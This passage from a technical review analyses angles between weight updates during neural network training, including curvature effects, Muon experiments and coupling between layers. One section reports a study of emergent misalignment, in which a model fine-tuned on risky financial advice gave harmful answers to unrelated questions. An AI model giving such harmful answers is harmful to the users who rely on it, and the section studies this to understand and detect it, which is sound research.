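Now suppose that there is no momentum and that every update is the sum of a fixed drift of length μ and fresh random noise of length σ. Over T steps, the drift adds up to a length of μT, while the noise adds up to only about σ√T because it partly cancels. Two successive windows of T steps share only the drift, so their inner product is μ²T². Each window has a squared length of μ²T² + σ²T, so

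cosine = μ²T / (μ²T + σ²)

If μ²/σ² is 0.001, the cosine between single updates is 0.001, so the angle is hard to distinguish from 90 degrees. Between windows of 1,000 steps, the cosine is 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. A study of single updates could therefore miss a consistent direction that would be clear from comparing checkpoints of the same training run.

### Curvature and reversal

Curvature can make successive updates point in opposite directions. For a single weight x with the loss λx²/2, where λ is the curvature, the gradient is λx. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes x to (1 − ηλ)x, so the next gradient is 1 − ηλ times the current one. Successive steps point the same way if ηλ is below 1 and in opposite directions if it is above 1, because each step then overshoots the minimum.

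Training can still reduce the loss when its steps overshoot the minimum. With ηλ = 1.5, a weight that starts at 8 moves to −4, then 2, then −1. Each step goes in the opposite direction to the previous one and cuts the loss to a quarter. The loss rises only when ηλ exceeds 2. Gradient descent on the full dataset often drives neural networks close to this limit, which researchers call the edge of stability.

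A network's loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. Suppose one part of the update has length 1 and reverses at every step, while another has length 0.1 and never changes. The angle between successive updates is then 169 degrees. But the reversing part cancels over two steps, so successive two-step displacements point in the same direction.

Noise can produce a negative cosine without any overshooting. Suppose that x has already settled near its minimum, and that each gradient contains fresh noise. A noisy step pushes x away, and later gradients pull it back. Once the size of these fluctuations is steady, the cosine between successive displacements of T steps is

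−(1 − (1 − ηλ)^T)/2

For single steps this cosine equals −ηλ/2, so an ηλ of only 0.06 gives a cosine of −0.03. For long windows it approaches −0.5, an angle of 120 degrees, because three widely separated positions A, B and C are almost independent, and B is added in the displacement B − A but subtracted in C − B.

| Steps in each window | Momentum of 0.9, no drift | Drift with μ²/σ² = 0.001 | Settled weight with ηλ = 0.06 |
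|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.001 | −0.03 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

As the window grows, the agreement caused by momentum fades, the agreement caused by drift increases, and successive updates of settled weights oppose each other more strongly. Measuring the angle over several window lengths is therefore much more informative than measuring it over one.

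### Muon in models of up to a billion parameters

Chen and colleagues measured the cosine between consecutive updates while training language models with 22 million, 130 million and 1 billion parameters. They used two optimisers, Muon without momentum for the attention and MLP matrices and AdamW for the remaining weights. They measured cosines only for the matrices that Muon updated.

The 130-million-parameter model was trained on 5.2 billion tokens at four different peak learning rates. The median cosine between successive updates in each run was between −0.048 and −0.032, or angles of 91.8 to 92.8 degrees. Muon updated 92 million of the weights, and the cosine between two random vectors with that many entries would typically differ from zero by only about 0.0001. Real updates have fewer independent directions, so chance could produce larger cosines, but the median was negative in all four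 runs, which also makes chance an unlikely explanation.

The comparison for the 1-billion-parameter model covered batches of 128, 256 and 512 text sequences, with about 40 billion tokens for each batch size. The cosines were again negative but far from −1, and most negative with the largest batch. Two small image classifiers and a small transformer showed the same effect of batch size. Even when these small networks used the full dataset at every step, successive updates never pointed in exactly opposite directions.

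Batch size probably affects the cosine because Muon's steps have about the same length however small the gradient is. With a larger batch there is less noise, so the pull back towards the minimum probably takes up a larger share of each step, which would make the cosine more negative. In the model of a settled weight, batch size should make no difference, because that model uses plain gradient descent, where a smaller gradient gives a shorter step and the amount of noise cancels out of the cosine.

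When Chen and colleagues added momentum of 0.95 to the 130-million-parameter model, the cosines between successive updates were positive throughout training, with a median of 0.712. This does not show that the gradients had started to point in similar directions, because successive running averages would have a cosine of 0.95 even if the gradients were independent. Muon then reshapes the running average, which changes that cosine by an unknown amount.

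### Comparing updates with the weights frozen

Chen and colleagues investigated separately why successive updates are nearly perpendicular and why their cosine, −0.03, is negative at all. They trained a four-layer transformer twice, with different random seeds and only eight sequences per batch. At 15 points in each run, they froze the weights, drew 16 independent minibatches and calculated the step Muon would take for each one. They compared all 120 pairs of steps at each point.

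| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Mean cosine with frozen weights, across the 15 points | 0.017 to 0.115 | 0.017 to 0.119 |
| Mean cosine between consecutive updates, constant learning rate | −0.0314 | −0.0324 |
| Share of consecutive pairs with a negative cosine | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With frozen weights, the expected cosine cannot be negative. Each step is the sum of a component shared by all minibatches and a component specific to its own minibatch, and only the shared component contributes to the average inner product. The low values in the first row show that minibatch noise alone can make the steps nearly perpendicular. Noise alone cannot explain why consecutive updates oppose each other, so that must come from the change in the weights between one step and the next.

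The control also indicates that the shared direction accounts for about 2–12% of the squared length of a step. If that direction reversed completely at every update while the noise stayed independent, the cosine would be only about −0.02 to −0.12. A cosine of −0.03 therefore does not necessarily mean that the opposition is weak.

In both runs, the mean cosine between successive updates of the same matrix was negative for all 28 matrices in the small transformer. AdamW was changing other weights at the same time, so the experiment cannot show which optimiser made the cosines negative. It also covers only one very small model.

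### Equal curvature with opposite alignment

For plain gradient descent on one weight, ηλ, the learning rate times the curvature, is enough to predict whether the next step will reverse. Chen and colleagues prove that no such rule holds for Muon, even without noise. They measure curvature as the difference between the actual change in the loss and the change predicted from the gradient alone, divided by the size of the step and of the gradient. They construct two cases with identical curvature by this measure, where the next update continues in the current direction in one case and reverses in the other.

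Their example has three independent directions with the same curvature. In each direction, Muon uses only the sign of the gradient and takes a step of fixed size, which lowers the gradient by η. The table gives the gradients in units of η.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient before the step | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.1, 1.1, 1.2 |
| Gradient after the step | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.9, 0.1, 0.2 |
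| Directions that reverse | All three | One |
| Cosine between the updates | −1 | 1/3 |

The gradients add up to 2.4 in both cases, so the curvature measure is the same, and the step also lowers the loss by the same amount. But the next update reverses completely in one case and mostly agrees with the previous update in the other. With Muon, how much the update reverses depends on how many directions have a gradient small enough for the step to overshoot.

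Cosines from different optimisers are also hard to compare because the optimisers weight directions differently. In plain gradient descent, directions with large gradients dominate the cosine, while Muon gives all directions equal weight. If a very large gradient reverses in one direction and a tiny one stays the same in another, the cosine is close to −1 for gradient descent but zero for Muon. When Chen and colleagues replaced Muon with stochastic gradient descent in the 130-million-parameter model, successive updates opposed each other more strongly and less steadily. Part of that change may come from the difference in weighting.

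Chen and colleagues also tested whether the sign of the cosine predicts progress by halving, keeping or doubling Muon's learning rate partway through training. In the 130-million-parameter model, the average Muon step immediately after the change lowered the loss by 0.019 at the halved rate and raised it by 0.133 at the doubled rate. The cosine stayed negative at all three rates, so its sign did not predict whether a step would help. Doubling the rate made the cosine more negative at first, but it then drifted back towards its earlier value. By the end of training, the model with the doubled rate had the lowest validation loss.

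### Earlier evidence from whole epochs

Two years earlier, Singh, He and colleagues (2024), in *Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, found opposing movements on a much larger time scale. They trained ResNet50, an image classifier, on the ImageNet dataset and saved its weights after each of 90 epochs, or passes through the data. Soon after training began, the angle between the weights' displacements over successive epochs became obtuse. The angle was larger with momentum, and larger still with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step.

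Singh and colleagues found this surprising, since momentum should make successive updates point in similar directions. But one epoch was about 5,000 steps, and with independent gradients, momentum of 0.9 gives a cosine of only 0.001 between successive updates over windows of that length. Momentum also usually increases the total effect of each gradient, about tenfold at 0.9, unless the learning rate is lowered to compensate. Larger effective steps would make the weights start fluctuating around a minimum sooner, after which the angle between successive long displacements tends towards 120 degrees.

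The paper's explanation assumes a quadratic loss and simplified momentum that resets every two steps. It derives upper and lower bounds on the inner product of successive steps. The lower bound becomes negative once the learning rate exceeds a threshold that depends on the steepest curvature, the momentum and the weight decay. This shows that opposing steps are possible, but the proof covers only single steps, whereas the angles were measured over whole epochs.

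The weights changed direction more overall in the run with more sharply opposed displacements, so the opposition did not keep them near where they started. Singh and colleagues measured this by averaging the cosine between the weights themselves over every pair of saved points. With both momentum and weight decay, which produced the more sharply opposed displacements, the average was 0.764 and the network reached about 76% accuracy. With neither, the average was 0.979 and accuracy was 68.7%.

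### Zigzagging as an explanation for Adam

Researchers sometimes infer the shape of the path that weights take during training from the loss alone. In *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain why the loss of language models falls slowly, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. Their derivation assumes that the weights move smoothly along the gradient. Most of their experiments use the Adam optimiser, which does not follow the gradient exactly, so they suggest that it zigzags and follows the gradient on average.

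They tested the assumption on a one-layer network that learns to copy another. When they plotted the loss against the accumulated learning rate, the curves for different small learning rates coincided. This is good evidence that the average path is the same at each rate, but it does not show whether Adam zigzags around that path. A path with sideways movements that cancel could have much the same loss curve as a smooth one.

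During these runs, Liu and colleagues recorded the loss, the spread of the output scores and the length of the weight vector, none of which gives the angle between updates. In one set of runs they also saved the weights every 200 steps. Those saves are enough to calculate the angles between displacements from one save to the next, but not between single updates, so the zigzag remains a plausible guess.

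Liu and colleagues' account of later training in language models also rests on indirect evidence. In Pythia, the spread of the output scores stops growing while the loss continues to fall, from which they infer that the weights are then mainly turning rather than growing. Measuring the angle between the weights at successive checkpoints could test this directly.

### Forgetting and the space of weight changes

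If angles between weight changes reflect what a model is learning, they might reveal when its behaviour is about to change. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) studied a sudden loss of ability. They trained a language model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people.

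Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. But briefly retraining the model on half of the original questions restored nearly full accuracy on the other half. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost the ability to use its knowledge in answers, rather than the knowledge itself.

They then compared the column spaces of the weight changes in different stages. The first 150 steps on the new people changed the weights in nearly the same space as the original question training. Later steps changed them in a clearly different space, particularly in the bottom layers and the input embeddings (the table that turns tokens into starting vectors). They inferred that the first 150 steps mainly undid the original question training.

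The angle alone cannot support that inference, because it would also be small if those steps had continued the original training. The collapse in accuracy and the shape of the loss are better evidence. At the start of the new stage, the directions that reduced the loss on the two sets of questions were opposed. An ordinary cosine between the two weight changes could provide further evidence, since it should be negative if the second change undoes the first.

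Subspace angles also need their own baseline. A measured weight change usually has some component in every direction, so the angle depends on how many directions count as part of its space. If the space includes a quarter of all directions, a random vector typically makes an angle of about 60 degrees with it, not 90.

An intervention provides stronger evidence for the role of the bottom layers. Freezing them during later training raised accuracy on earlier tasks from 11% to 44%, while the other methods Zheng and colleagues tried, apart from replaying old data, reached at most 22%. This confirms that changes in these layers reduce accuracy on earlier tasks, but it does not show that the angle of the changes causes the reduction.

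### A spike that did not track misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as risky financial advice, starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Earlier work had linked its onset to a sudden turn in the path of the weights during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for the same turn while training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed.

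They saved the adapter weights v every five steps and calculated

cos(v_(t+5) − v_t, v_(t−5) − v_t)

The second vector points backwards in time, so the sign is the opposite of the usual one, with −1 for a straight path and +1 for a complete reversal. The measure compares displacements over five steps rather than single updates, and Rao and colleagues excluded displacements too short to be reliable.

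At every 25th checkpoint, the model answered eight harmless questions 50 times each, and another language model judged the answers for misalignment. The cosine spiked around step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not match the rise and fall of the misalignment scores. In later phases the spike did not recur, and the cosine had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. These fluctuations grew larger in later phases.

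This negative result is useful, though the comparison is loose. The spike comes from a run with a single adapter, while the misalignment scores that Rao and colleagues compare it with come from a run with adapters throughout the model. Misalignment also dropped sharply after only five steps of training on safe advice, and displacements that span five steps on either side can hardly resolve a change that fast.

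A short period of safe training at first seemed to protect the model from becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the protection largely disappeared. An angle that tracked the original scores might therefore have reflected the effect of answer length.

### Similar accuracy from nearly perpendicular changes

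Two models can also reach similar performance through weight changes that have almost nothing in common. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with two methods, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and evolution strategies. GRPO generates several answers to each question and uses gradients to make the better ones more likely. Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights of many copies of the model, score each copy, and move the weights towards the noise that gave the best scores, without using gradients.

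| Task | Original model | Evolution strategies, 300 steps | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 20.5% | 78.6% | 74.5% |
| Maths problems | 61.8% | 74.0% | 68.8% |
| Chemistry | 63.4% | 76.5% | 74.9% |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 83.7% | 88.1% | 86.6% |

The cosine between the two methods' weight changes was around 0.0001. Each change is the total displacement from the original model, so this cosine doesn't directly measure the angle between successive updates within either method. With four billion weights, random vectors would have a typical cosine of 0.000016, so the measured value is tiny but probably not due to chance alone.

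Hoy and colleagues attribute the near-right angle to the randomness of evolution strategies. Most directions in weight space hardly affect the task, and the method moves randomly along them. Over 500 steps, the squared distance of the weights from their starting point grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps, as in a random walk. This implies that the updates are nearly perpendicular to each other on average, since a substantial drift in one direction would make the squared distance grow faster.

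The random walk may not fully explain the small cosine. After training on Countdown, the evolution-strategies displacement was 87 times as long as GRPO's. If it had contained GRPO's entire displacement plus unrelated movement, the cosine between the two would have been about 1/87, or 0.011. The reported cosine is roughly a hundred times smaller. If the length ratio was similar in the runs used to measure the cosine, either the two methods improved the model by moving its weights in largely different directions, or most of GRPO's displacement was also irrelevant to the task.

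Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights from evolution strategies and GRPO in different proportions, and accuracy changed smoothly from one to the other without collapsing, so the right angle does not mean that the two solutions are incompatible. The models did differ outside their training tasks. After training on all four tasks in turn, accuracy on a broad test of knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8% with evolution strategies (100 steps per task) but risen to 78.3% with GRPO.

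## Whether different layers' weights change together

The angle between two successive updates of one layer is well defined because matching entries in the two updates refer to the same weight. Entries in updates to two different layers have no such matching, even when the layers are the same size, so the cosine between those updates depends on an arbitrary choice of which entries to pair.

### The relabelling problem

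In each layer's MLP, one weight matrix maps the hidden state to a set of hidden neurons, and another maps their outputs back to the residual stream. The order of the neurons is arbitrary. If neurons 1 and 2 swap places in both matrices, the MLP computes the same function. Common optimisers such as AdamW also train the swapped network exactly as they would the original, with the updates swapped too.

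Suppose a training step changes one incoming weight of neuron 1 in layer 3 and the corresponding weight of neuron 1 in layer 9. With three neurons per layer, both updates are (1, 0, 0) and their cosine is 1. Swapping neurons 1 and 2 in layer 9 changes that layer's update to (0, 1, 0) and the cosine to 0, although the network still computes the same function and learns in the same way.

In this example, the average cosine over all orders of the neurons is 1/3. With 4,096 neurons, it would be 1/4,096. Random starting weights put each layer's neurons in an arbitrary order, so a raw cosine close to zero is normal even for layers whose weight changes are perfectly coordinated. The angle between successive updates of the same layer doesn't have this problem, because reordering the layer's neurons reorders both updates in the same way.

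Many networks use the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights can also change the angle between two layers' weights without changing the network's function.

### What can be compared instead

All layers share the residual stream, so any reordering of its entries has to apply to every layer, which leaves the angles between layers unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare each weight matrix across layers on the side that connects to the stream. In a Llama-style transformer, the query, key and value matrices (Q, K and V) of attention and the Gate and Up matrices of the MLP read from the stream. The attention output matrix (O) and the Down matrix of the MLP write to it.

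Researchers find a matrix's main input and output directions with the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into a sum of patterns. Each pattern has an input direction, an output direction and a strength. It maps an input along the input direction to an output along the output direction, multiplied by the strength.

Another option is to compare the layers' Jacobians. A layer's Jacobian is a table of how fast each entry of its increment changes with each entry of the incoming hidden state. Both the increment and the incoming state belong to the residual stream, so the Jacobians of two layers can be compared directly.

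| What researchers compare | Why relabelling neurons has no effect |
|---|---|
| The changes that two layers' updates make to the model's output | All layers share the same output |
| The singular directions that face the stream | All layers share the same stream |
| The layers' Jacobians | Their inputs and increments both belong to the stream |
| Each layer's path through training | The cosines compare a layer only with itself |

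Each substitute needs its own baseline. For example, updates to two layers that both lower the loss on the same minibatch will tend to raise the scores of the same correct tokens, so their effects on the output should agree somewhat even if neither layer influences how the other learns.

### Gradients that agree before training begins

Gradients can have similar directions in different layers before training has changed any weights. In *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026) trained a 16-layer network with residual connections to recognise handwritten digits. They averaged the absolute cosine between the strongest input directions of neighbouring layers. For random directions, this average would be about 0.05.

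The gradients scored 0.95 when first calculated, while the weights scored 0.04. The weights' score rose to 0.96 during training. In networks without residual connections, the gradients' score was at the random level by the end of training, and the weights' score never exceeded 0.36.

This measures whether layers learn together, but much of the agreement follows from the forward pass. For a single input, the gradient of a layer's weights is an error signal multiplied by the hidden state that the layer reads, so the gradient's input direction is the direction of that state. The cosine between two layers' input directions is therefore the cosine between their hidden states. If the hidden state turns by 0.45 radians from one layer to the next, as is typical in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, that cosine would be 0.90. Neighbouring layers can therefore have gradients with similar input directions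 even if they learn to do different things with the input. In the digit network, the strongest output directions of the trained weights also agreed (0.94), so the layers shared more than input directions.

Gradients can also agree without leaving the weights aligned. When Jeong and colleagues removed the ReLU activation but kept the residual connections, the accumulated gradients still scored 0.85, but the weights scored only 0.26. Without a nonlinear step, layers can change in ways that compensate for each other and leave the network's function the same. The loss does not penalise these changes, and they build up under the Adam optimiser. In one run that started from very small weights, the alignment reached 0.99 after the first pass through the data and fell to about 0.19 by the fifteenth. In a separate run, removing the compensating changes from every update kept the alignment between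 0.83 and 0.93 over the period when it would otherwise have collapsed.

Jeong and colleagues also examined the finished weights of Llama-3.1-8B, where random directions would score about 0.01.

| Matrix | Side that faces the stream | Mean alignment of neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|
| O | Output | 0.89 |
| Q | Input | 0.82 |
| Gate | Input | 0.80 |
| K | Input | 0.77 |
| Down | Output | 0.70 |
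| Up | Input | 0.61 |
| V | Input | 0.13 |

These figures describe the result of learning, so they don't show whether the layers changed at the same time. High alignment may also not be essential to good performance. In a small transformer with eight layers, removing the MLP's activation cut the alignment of the Gate matrices from 0.66 to 0.37 but raised perplexity by only about 3%.

### Layers that make progress in the same steps

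We can compare when layers learn without matching their weights, which we would have to do to compare the directions in which they change. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) multiplied each weight's change in a training step by its gradient on the whole training set, then added up the results for each layer. The total estimates how much that layer's change raised or lowered the loss in that step.

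One study trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits and found the 20 steps in which each layer made the most progress on each digit. On average, 9.4 of these peaks occurred at the same step in all three layers. Randomly shifting each layer's record by up to two steps reduced the average to 0.4.

The layers made progress at the same time, but they may not have influenced each other. They all learned from the same minibatches, and an unusually helpful minibatch could produce a peak in every layer.

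Freezing a layer is a better test of whether it influences the others. In ResNet-20, a small image classifier, Lan and colleagues kept the last layer at its random starting weights. The training loss ended up lower, but the other layers, especially the nearest ones, contributed less to reducing it. Freezing the first layer also made its neighbours contribute less. These experiments used only small image classifiers, and they note that transformers might behave differently.

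### Pushing one layer and measuring the others

Lee (2026), in *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training*, briefly disturbed layers at many points in training. This method can show when a layer's influence on the others appears, whereas freezing a layer for all of training cannot. The networks were fully connected, with no attention or residual connections, so they were not transformers.

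Each network had five layers and learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, training on 40% of the 12,769 possible questions. Small networks often fit the training examples of such tasks early but keep changing long afterwards, so one can follow how the influence between layers develops. Lee trained 512 networks with AdamW and another 512 with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to every gradient step. Both methods calculated each gradient from all the training examples.

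The experiment had four steps:

1. Copy the network partway through training.
2. Push one layer of the copy during its next 32 updates, changing the layer's weights by about a tenth of their overall size.
3. Train the copy and the original under identical conditions, including the same random noise.
4. Compare the other layers of the two networks.

Lee compared layers by their stable rank, which doesn't require matching their neurons. The stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of all the patterns in a layer, divided by the squared strength of the strongest pattern. A layer with strengths 3, 1 and 1 has a stable rank of 11/9, or about 1.2, while three equal strengths give 3. The push moved the weights in the direction that raises the stable rank fastest.

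Another layer's response is the change in its stable rank divided by the change in the pushed layer's stable rank. For each pair of layers, Lee took the geometric mean of the responses in the two directions. Lee left out layer 1 because it is the only one that reads the input directly.

Responses to pushes made in the first 15,000 steps were small and had no stable order. In 30% of the AdamW networks and 26% of the Langevin networks, the average response was largest between neighbouring layers, smaller between layers two apart and smallest between layers three apart. If all six possible orders were equally likely, about 17% of networks would show this one. For pushes made from step 60,000 onwards, 99.6% of the AdamW networks and 92.1% of the Langevin networks showed it.

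The order is very consistent, but the differences that determine it are often small. The table shows the late responses, 511 steps after the push began.

| Pair of layers | Distance | AdamW | Langevin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 6.93% | 1.14% |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 6.93% | 2.30% |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 3.10% | 1.08% |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 6.42% | 1.24% |
| 3 and 5 | 2 | 2.89% | 0.87% |
| 2 and 5 | 3 | 2.65% | 0.50% |

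With AdamW, layers 2 and 4 influenced each other about twice as much as neighbouring layers 4 and 5. Much of the apparent weakening with distance arises because layer 5 responds weakly and belongs to only one of the three neighbouring pairs but to the only pair three layers apart. After Lee adjusted for each layer's overall strength, the typical response between layers two apart was 0.93 times that between neighbours with AdamW and 0.94 times with Langevin training. Neighbours still responded more strongly in 99.4% of the AdamW networks but only 72.7% of the Langevin networks.

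Missing data also weakens the Langevin results. Those networks often lost most of their training accuracy for a few hundred steps, and Lee discarded copies affected by these collapses. Only 165 of the 512 networks had enough data left to compare early and late pushes. One step after the push began, when Lee could use all 512, the expected order appeared in 39.3% of them early in training and 82.4% late in training.

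Locality appeared even in networks that had not learned the general rule. Fourteen networks trained with AdamW fitted all their training examples but almost never answered new questions correctly, and all fourteen showed the same late order. Weaker pushes gave similar results.

### How the layers' effects on the output become similar

A push on one layer can alter another layer's next update in two ways. It changes the errors in the network's answers, which the other layer then helps to correct, and it changes how signals and gradients pass between the layers. Lee calculated that the second effect was about 2% as large as the first with AdamW and 5% to 16% as large with Langevin training.

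Two layers should therefore respond most to each other when pushing either one changes the answers in similar ways. To test this, Lee calculated how a push on each layer would change the 113 output scores on every training example, and took the cosine between the changes for two layers. The calculation counts score changes more when they affect the network's probabilities.

| Training | Neighbours | Two apart | Three apart |
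|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, step 10,000 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| AdamW, step 20,000 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| AdamW, step 30,000 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AdamW, step 40,000 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| AdamW, from step 60,000 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Langevin, step 20,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Langevin, step 40,000 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Langevin, from step 60,000 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

With AdamW, all the layers became much more alike in their effects, but neighbouring layers became more alike than distant ones only after step 20,000. By the end, the angles were about 24 degrees between neighbours and about 40 degrees between layers three apart. With Langevin training, they were about 83 and 89 degrees. So a pattern of influence can be reliable even when the angles are close to 90 degrees.

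These cosines compare the effects of artificial pushes, so they do not show whether the updates that training makes to two layers have similar effects. The cosines also depend heavily on the choice of push. When Lee changed a random pattern in each layer, or the tenth strongest pattern, the late cosines were at most 0.03 with AdamW and 0.01 with Langevin training.

Lee traces the similarity to the way neighbouring layers line up, with the strongest output direction of one matching the strongest input direction of the next. If the first layer multiplies a signal by 2 and the next multiplies it by 3, together they multiply it by 6. Strengthening either layer by 10% has the same effect, raising the total to 6.6.

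In the AdamW networks, the cosine between these directions rose to almost 1 by step 50,000. At step 20,000, networks whose neighbouring layers were more closely aligned also had stronger responses, with a correlation of 0.80. This correlation later disappeared, probably because almost all the networks were fully aligned by then. In the Langevin networks, the directions aligned only partially, and those of layers 2 and 3 never aligned.

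Lee derives the cause under Langevin training. Weight decay gradually removes patterns that only one of two neighbouring layers has. Shared patterns survive if their neurons switch on and off together. Layers 2 and 3 did not meet this condition, because many neurons in layer 2's strongest pattern were off for some of the examples.

This mechanism also suggests why similarity falls with distance. In a fully connected network, layer 2 can affect layer 5 only through layers 3 and 4, and some similarity is lost at each stage. Multiplying the three AdamW cosines between neighbouring layers gives 0.76, close to the 0.77 that Lee measured between layers 2 and 5. In a transformer, the residual stream carries each layer's output directly to all later layers, so the argument would need to be modified. Even in fully connected networks like Lee's, testing how far the influence extends would require more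 than five layers.

### Coupled Jacobians in language models

In language models, the best-known evidence of coordination between layers concerns the way they compute. Aubry and colleagues calculated each layer's Jacobian for a given token and tested whether the main singular directions of one layer were also those of another. For layers l and l′, they calculated

A = U′ᵀ J V′

where J is the Jacobian of layer l, and the columns of U′ and V′ are the K strongest output and input directions of layer l′. If the two layers share these directions in the same order, A equals S, a matrix with the K largest strengths of layer l on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The coupling score is

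coupling = 1 − ‖A − S‖ / (sum of the K largest strengths)

Suppose K = 1 and layer l responds only to changes along one direction, which it doubles. The score is 1 if layer l′ has the same main input and output directions, 0 if its main directions are perpendicular to those of layer l, and −1 if it has the same input direction but the opposite output direction.

In Pythia-6.9B and Pythia-12B, coupling started low and grew throughout training, and it became stronger between neighbouring layers than between distant ones. This resembles Lee's result, but coupling measures whether layers compute together, not whether their weights change together. It is based on Jacobians, which describe how a layer with fixed weights responds to a change in its input, not how its weights respond to a change in another layer. Coupled layers need not have parallel increments either, because two layers could respond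 identically to small changes in the stream while each adds a different constant vector to it.

Aubry and colleagues found that average coupling predicted benchmark scores across the language models they tested, with an R² of 0.8, so a straight-line fit accounted for 80% of the variation. Coupling predicted scores better than parameter count, depth or width did. This does not establish that coupling improves a model, because better data or longer training could raise both coupling and scores. Models from the same developer are also not independent cases. In small image transformers the R² was 0.93, but this figure combined checkpoints from different stages of training, and both coupling and accuracy rose during training.

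The cause of coupling is clearer in image classifiers. *Residual Alignment* (2024) reports that the main singular directions of the layers' Jacobians start out unrelated and align during training. These directions did not align when the residual connections were removed.

### Alignment under GELU and SwiGLU

Alignment between neighbouring layers can also fade as training continues. *Common Origins, Divergent Destinations* (2026) found that, in six language models from four families, the main directions of neighbouring layers' MLPs align early in training. This alignment starts near the output and spreads towards the input.

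The Pythia and BLOOM model families then keep this alignment, while OLMo-2 and TinyLlama gradually lose it. The MLPs in Pythia and BLOOM apply an activation function called GELU to each hidden neuron. Those in OLMo-2 and TinyLlama use SwiGLU, in which the Gate and Up matrices each produce a list of numbers. The MLP passes the Gate's list through an activation function, then multiplies the two lists entry by entry.

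This comes closer to measuring whether layers learn together than a Jacobian from a finished model does, because it tracks the weights over time. But it compares weights, which accumulate many updates, so it doesn't show whether the layers' individual updates are coordinated. Weights can also diverge while the gradients still agree, as in the digit network without ReLU.

The paper attributes the difference to the activation function, but it compares only two model families on each side, so other differences in design or training data could also explain it. Llama-3.1-8B casts some further doubt on the explanation, because it uses SwiGLU and yet its Gate and Down matrices are strongly aligned between neighbouring layers. The two results may be compatible, since separate matrices can stay aligned in the directions they read from or write to the residual stream even when their combined transformation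 is not aligned.

### Each layer's path through training

Training paths show learning more directly. Singh and colleagues averaged the cosines between saved weights, and a table of these cosines is called a trajectory map. A map can also describe a single layer, and two layers' maps can be compared even if their weight matrices differ in size.

Singh, He and colleagues later made trajectory maps for Pythia models spanning three orders of magnitude in size (*Hallmarks of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks & LLMs*). The average cosine between checkpoints rose with model size, from 0.65 to 0.82, so the weights of larger models changed direction less during training. In larger models, the Q, K and V matrices also followed more similar patterns at different depths. In the 160-million-parameter model, the middle layers were the last to settle into their final directions.

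The maps measure learning, but layers can have similar maps without learning together. If two layers each move at right angles to their starting weights, by a distance equal to the length of those weights, the cosine between each layer's first and last checkpoints is 0.71, whatever directions the two layers moved in. A learning rate that rises and falls at the same time for every layer could therefore give them similar maps even if neither affected the other. Lee's method would be a stronger test, because pushing one layer of a small transformer would show whether the other layers' paths change.

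### Implicit updates from the context

A transformer can learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing any weights. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, describe the effect of such examples as if they did change the weights. Let f be the vector that an MLP reads without the context, g the vector it reads with the context, and W its first weight matrix. The implicit update is

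ΔW = W(g − f)fᵀ / ‖f‖²

Applying W + ΔW to f gives exactly Wg, so the altered MLP gives the same output without the context as the original MLP gives with it. A second adjustment, to the MLP's output bias, accounts for the part of the context's effect that bypasses the MLP through the residual connection.

Innocenti and Achour trained small five-layer transformers to predict the values of a linear function from examples in the prompt. The cosines between different layers' implicit updates for the last token showed no consistent structure at any point in training.

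This measures whether layers compute together, despite the word "update", since the weights stay fixed while the model reads the prompt. The relabelling problem also makes the negative result hard to interpret. The cosine between two of these updates is the cosine between the two layers' vectors f multiplied by the cosine between their vectors W(g − f). The entries of W(g − f) correspond to hidden neurons, whose order is arbitrary in each layer, so the result could look unstructured even if the context had the same effect on the stream in every layer. Comparing g − f directly would avoid most of this problem.

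Innocenti and Achour also compared the implicit updates for different tokens within each layer. Relabelling doesn't affect these comparisons because it reorders all of a layer's updates in the same way. The tables of cosines looked similar from layer to layer, so the context's effects on different tokens did have a common structure across layers.

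## What would count as collective behaviour

Liquid water and water vapour are made of the same molecules but differ in how those molecules behave together. If layers act together, a network might also have distinct collective states. Physicists identify such states with an order parameter, a quantity measured over a whole system whose value distinguishes one phase from another. An average angle is a natural candidate for an order parameter, although most averages do not qualify.

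### Order parameters and control parameters

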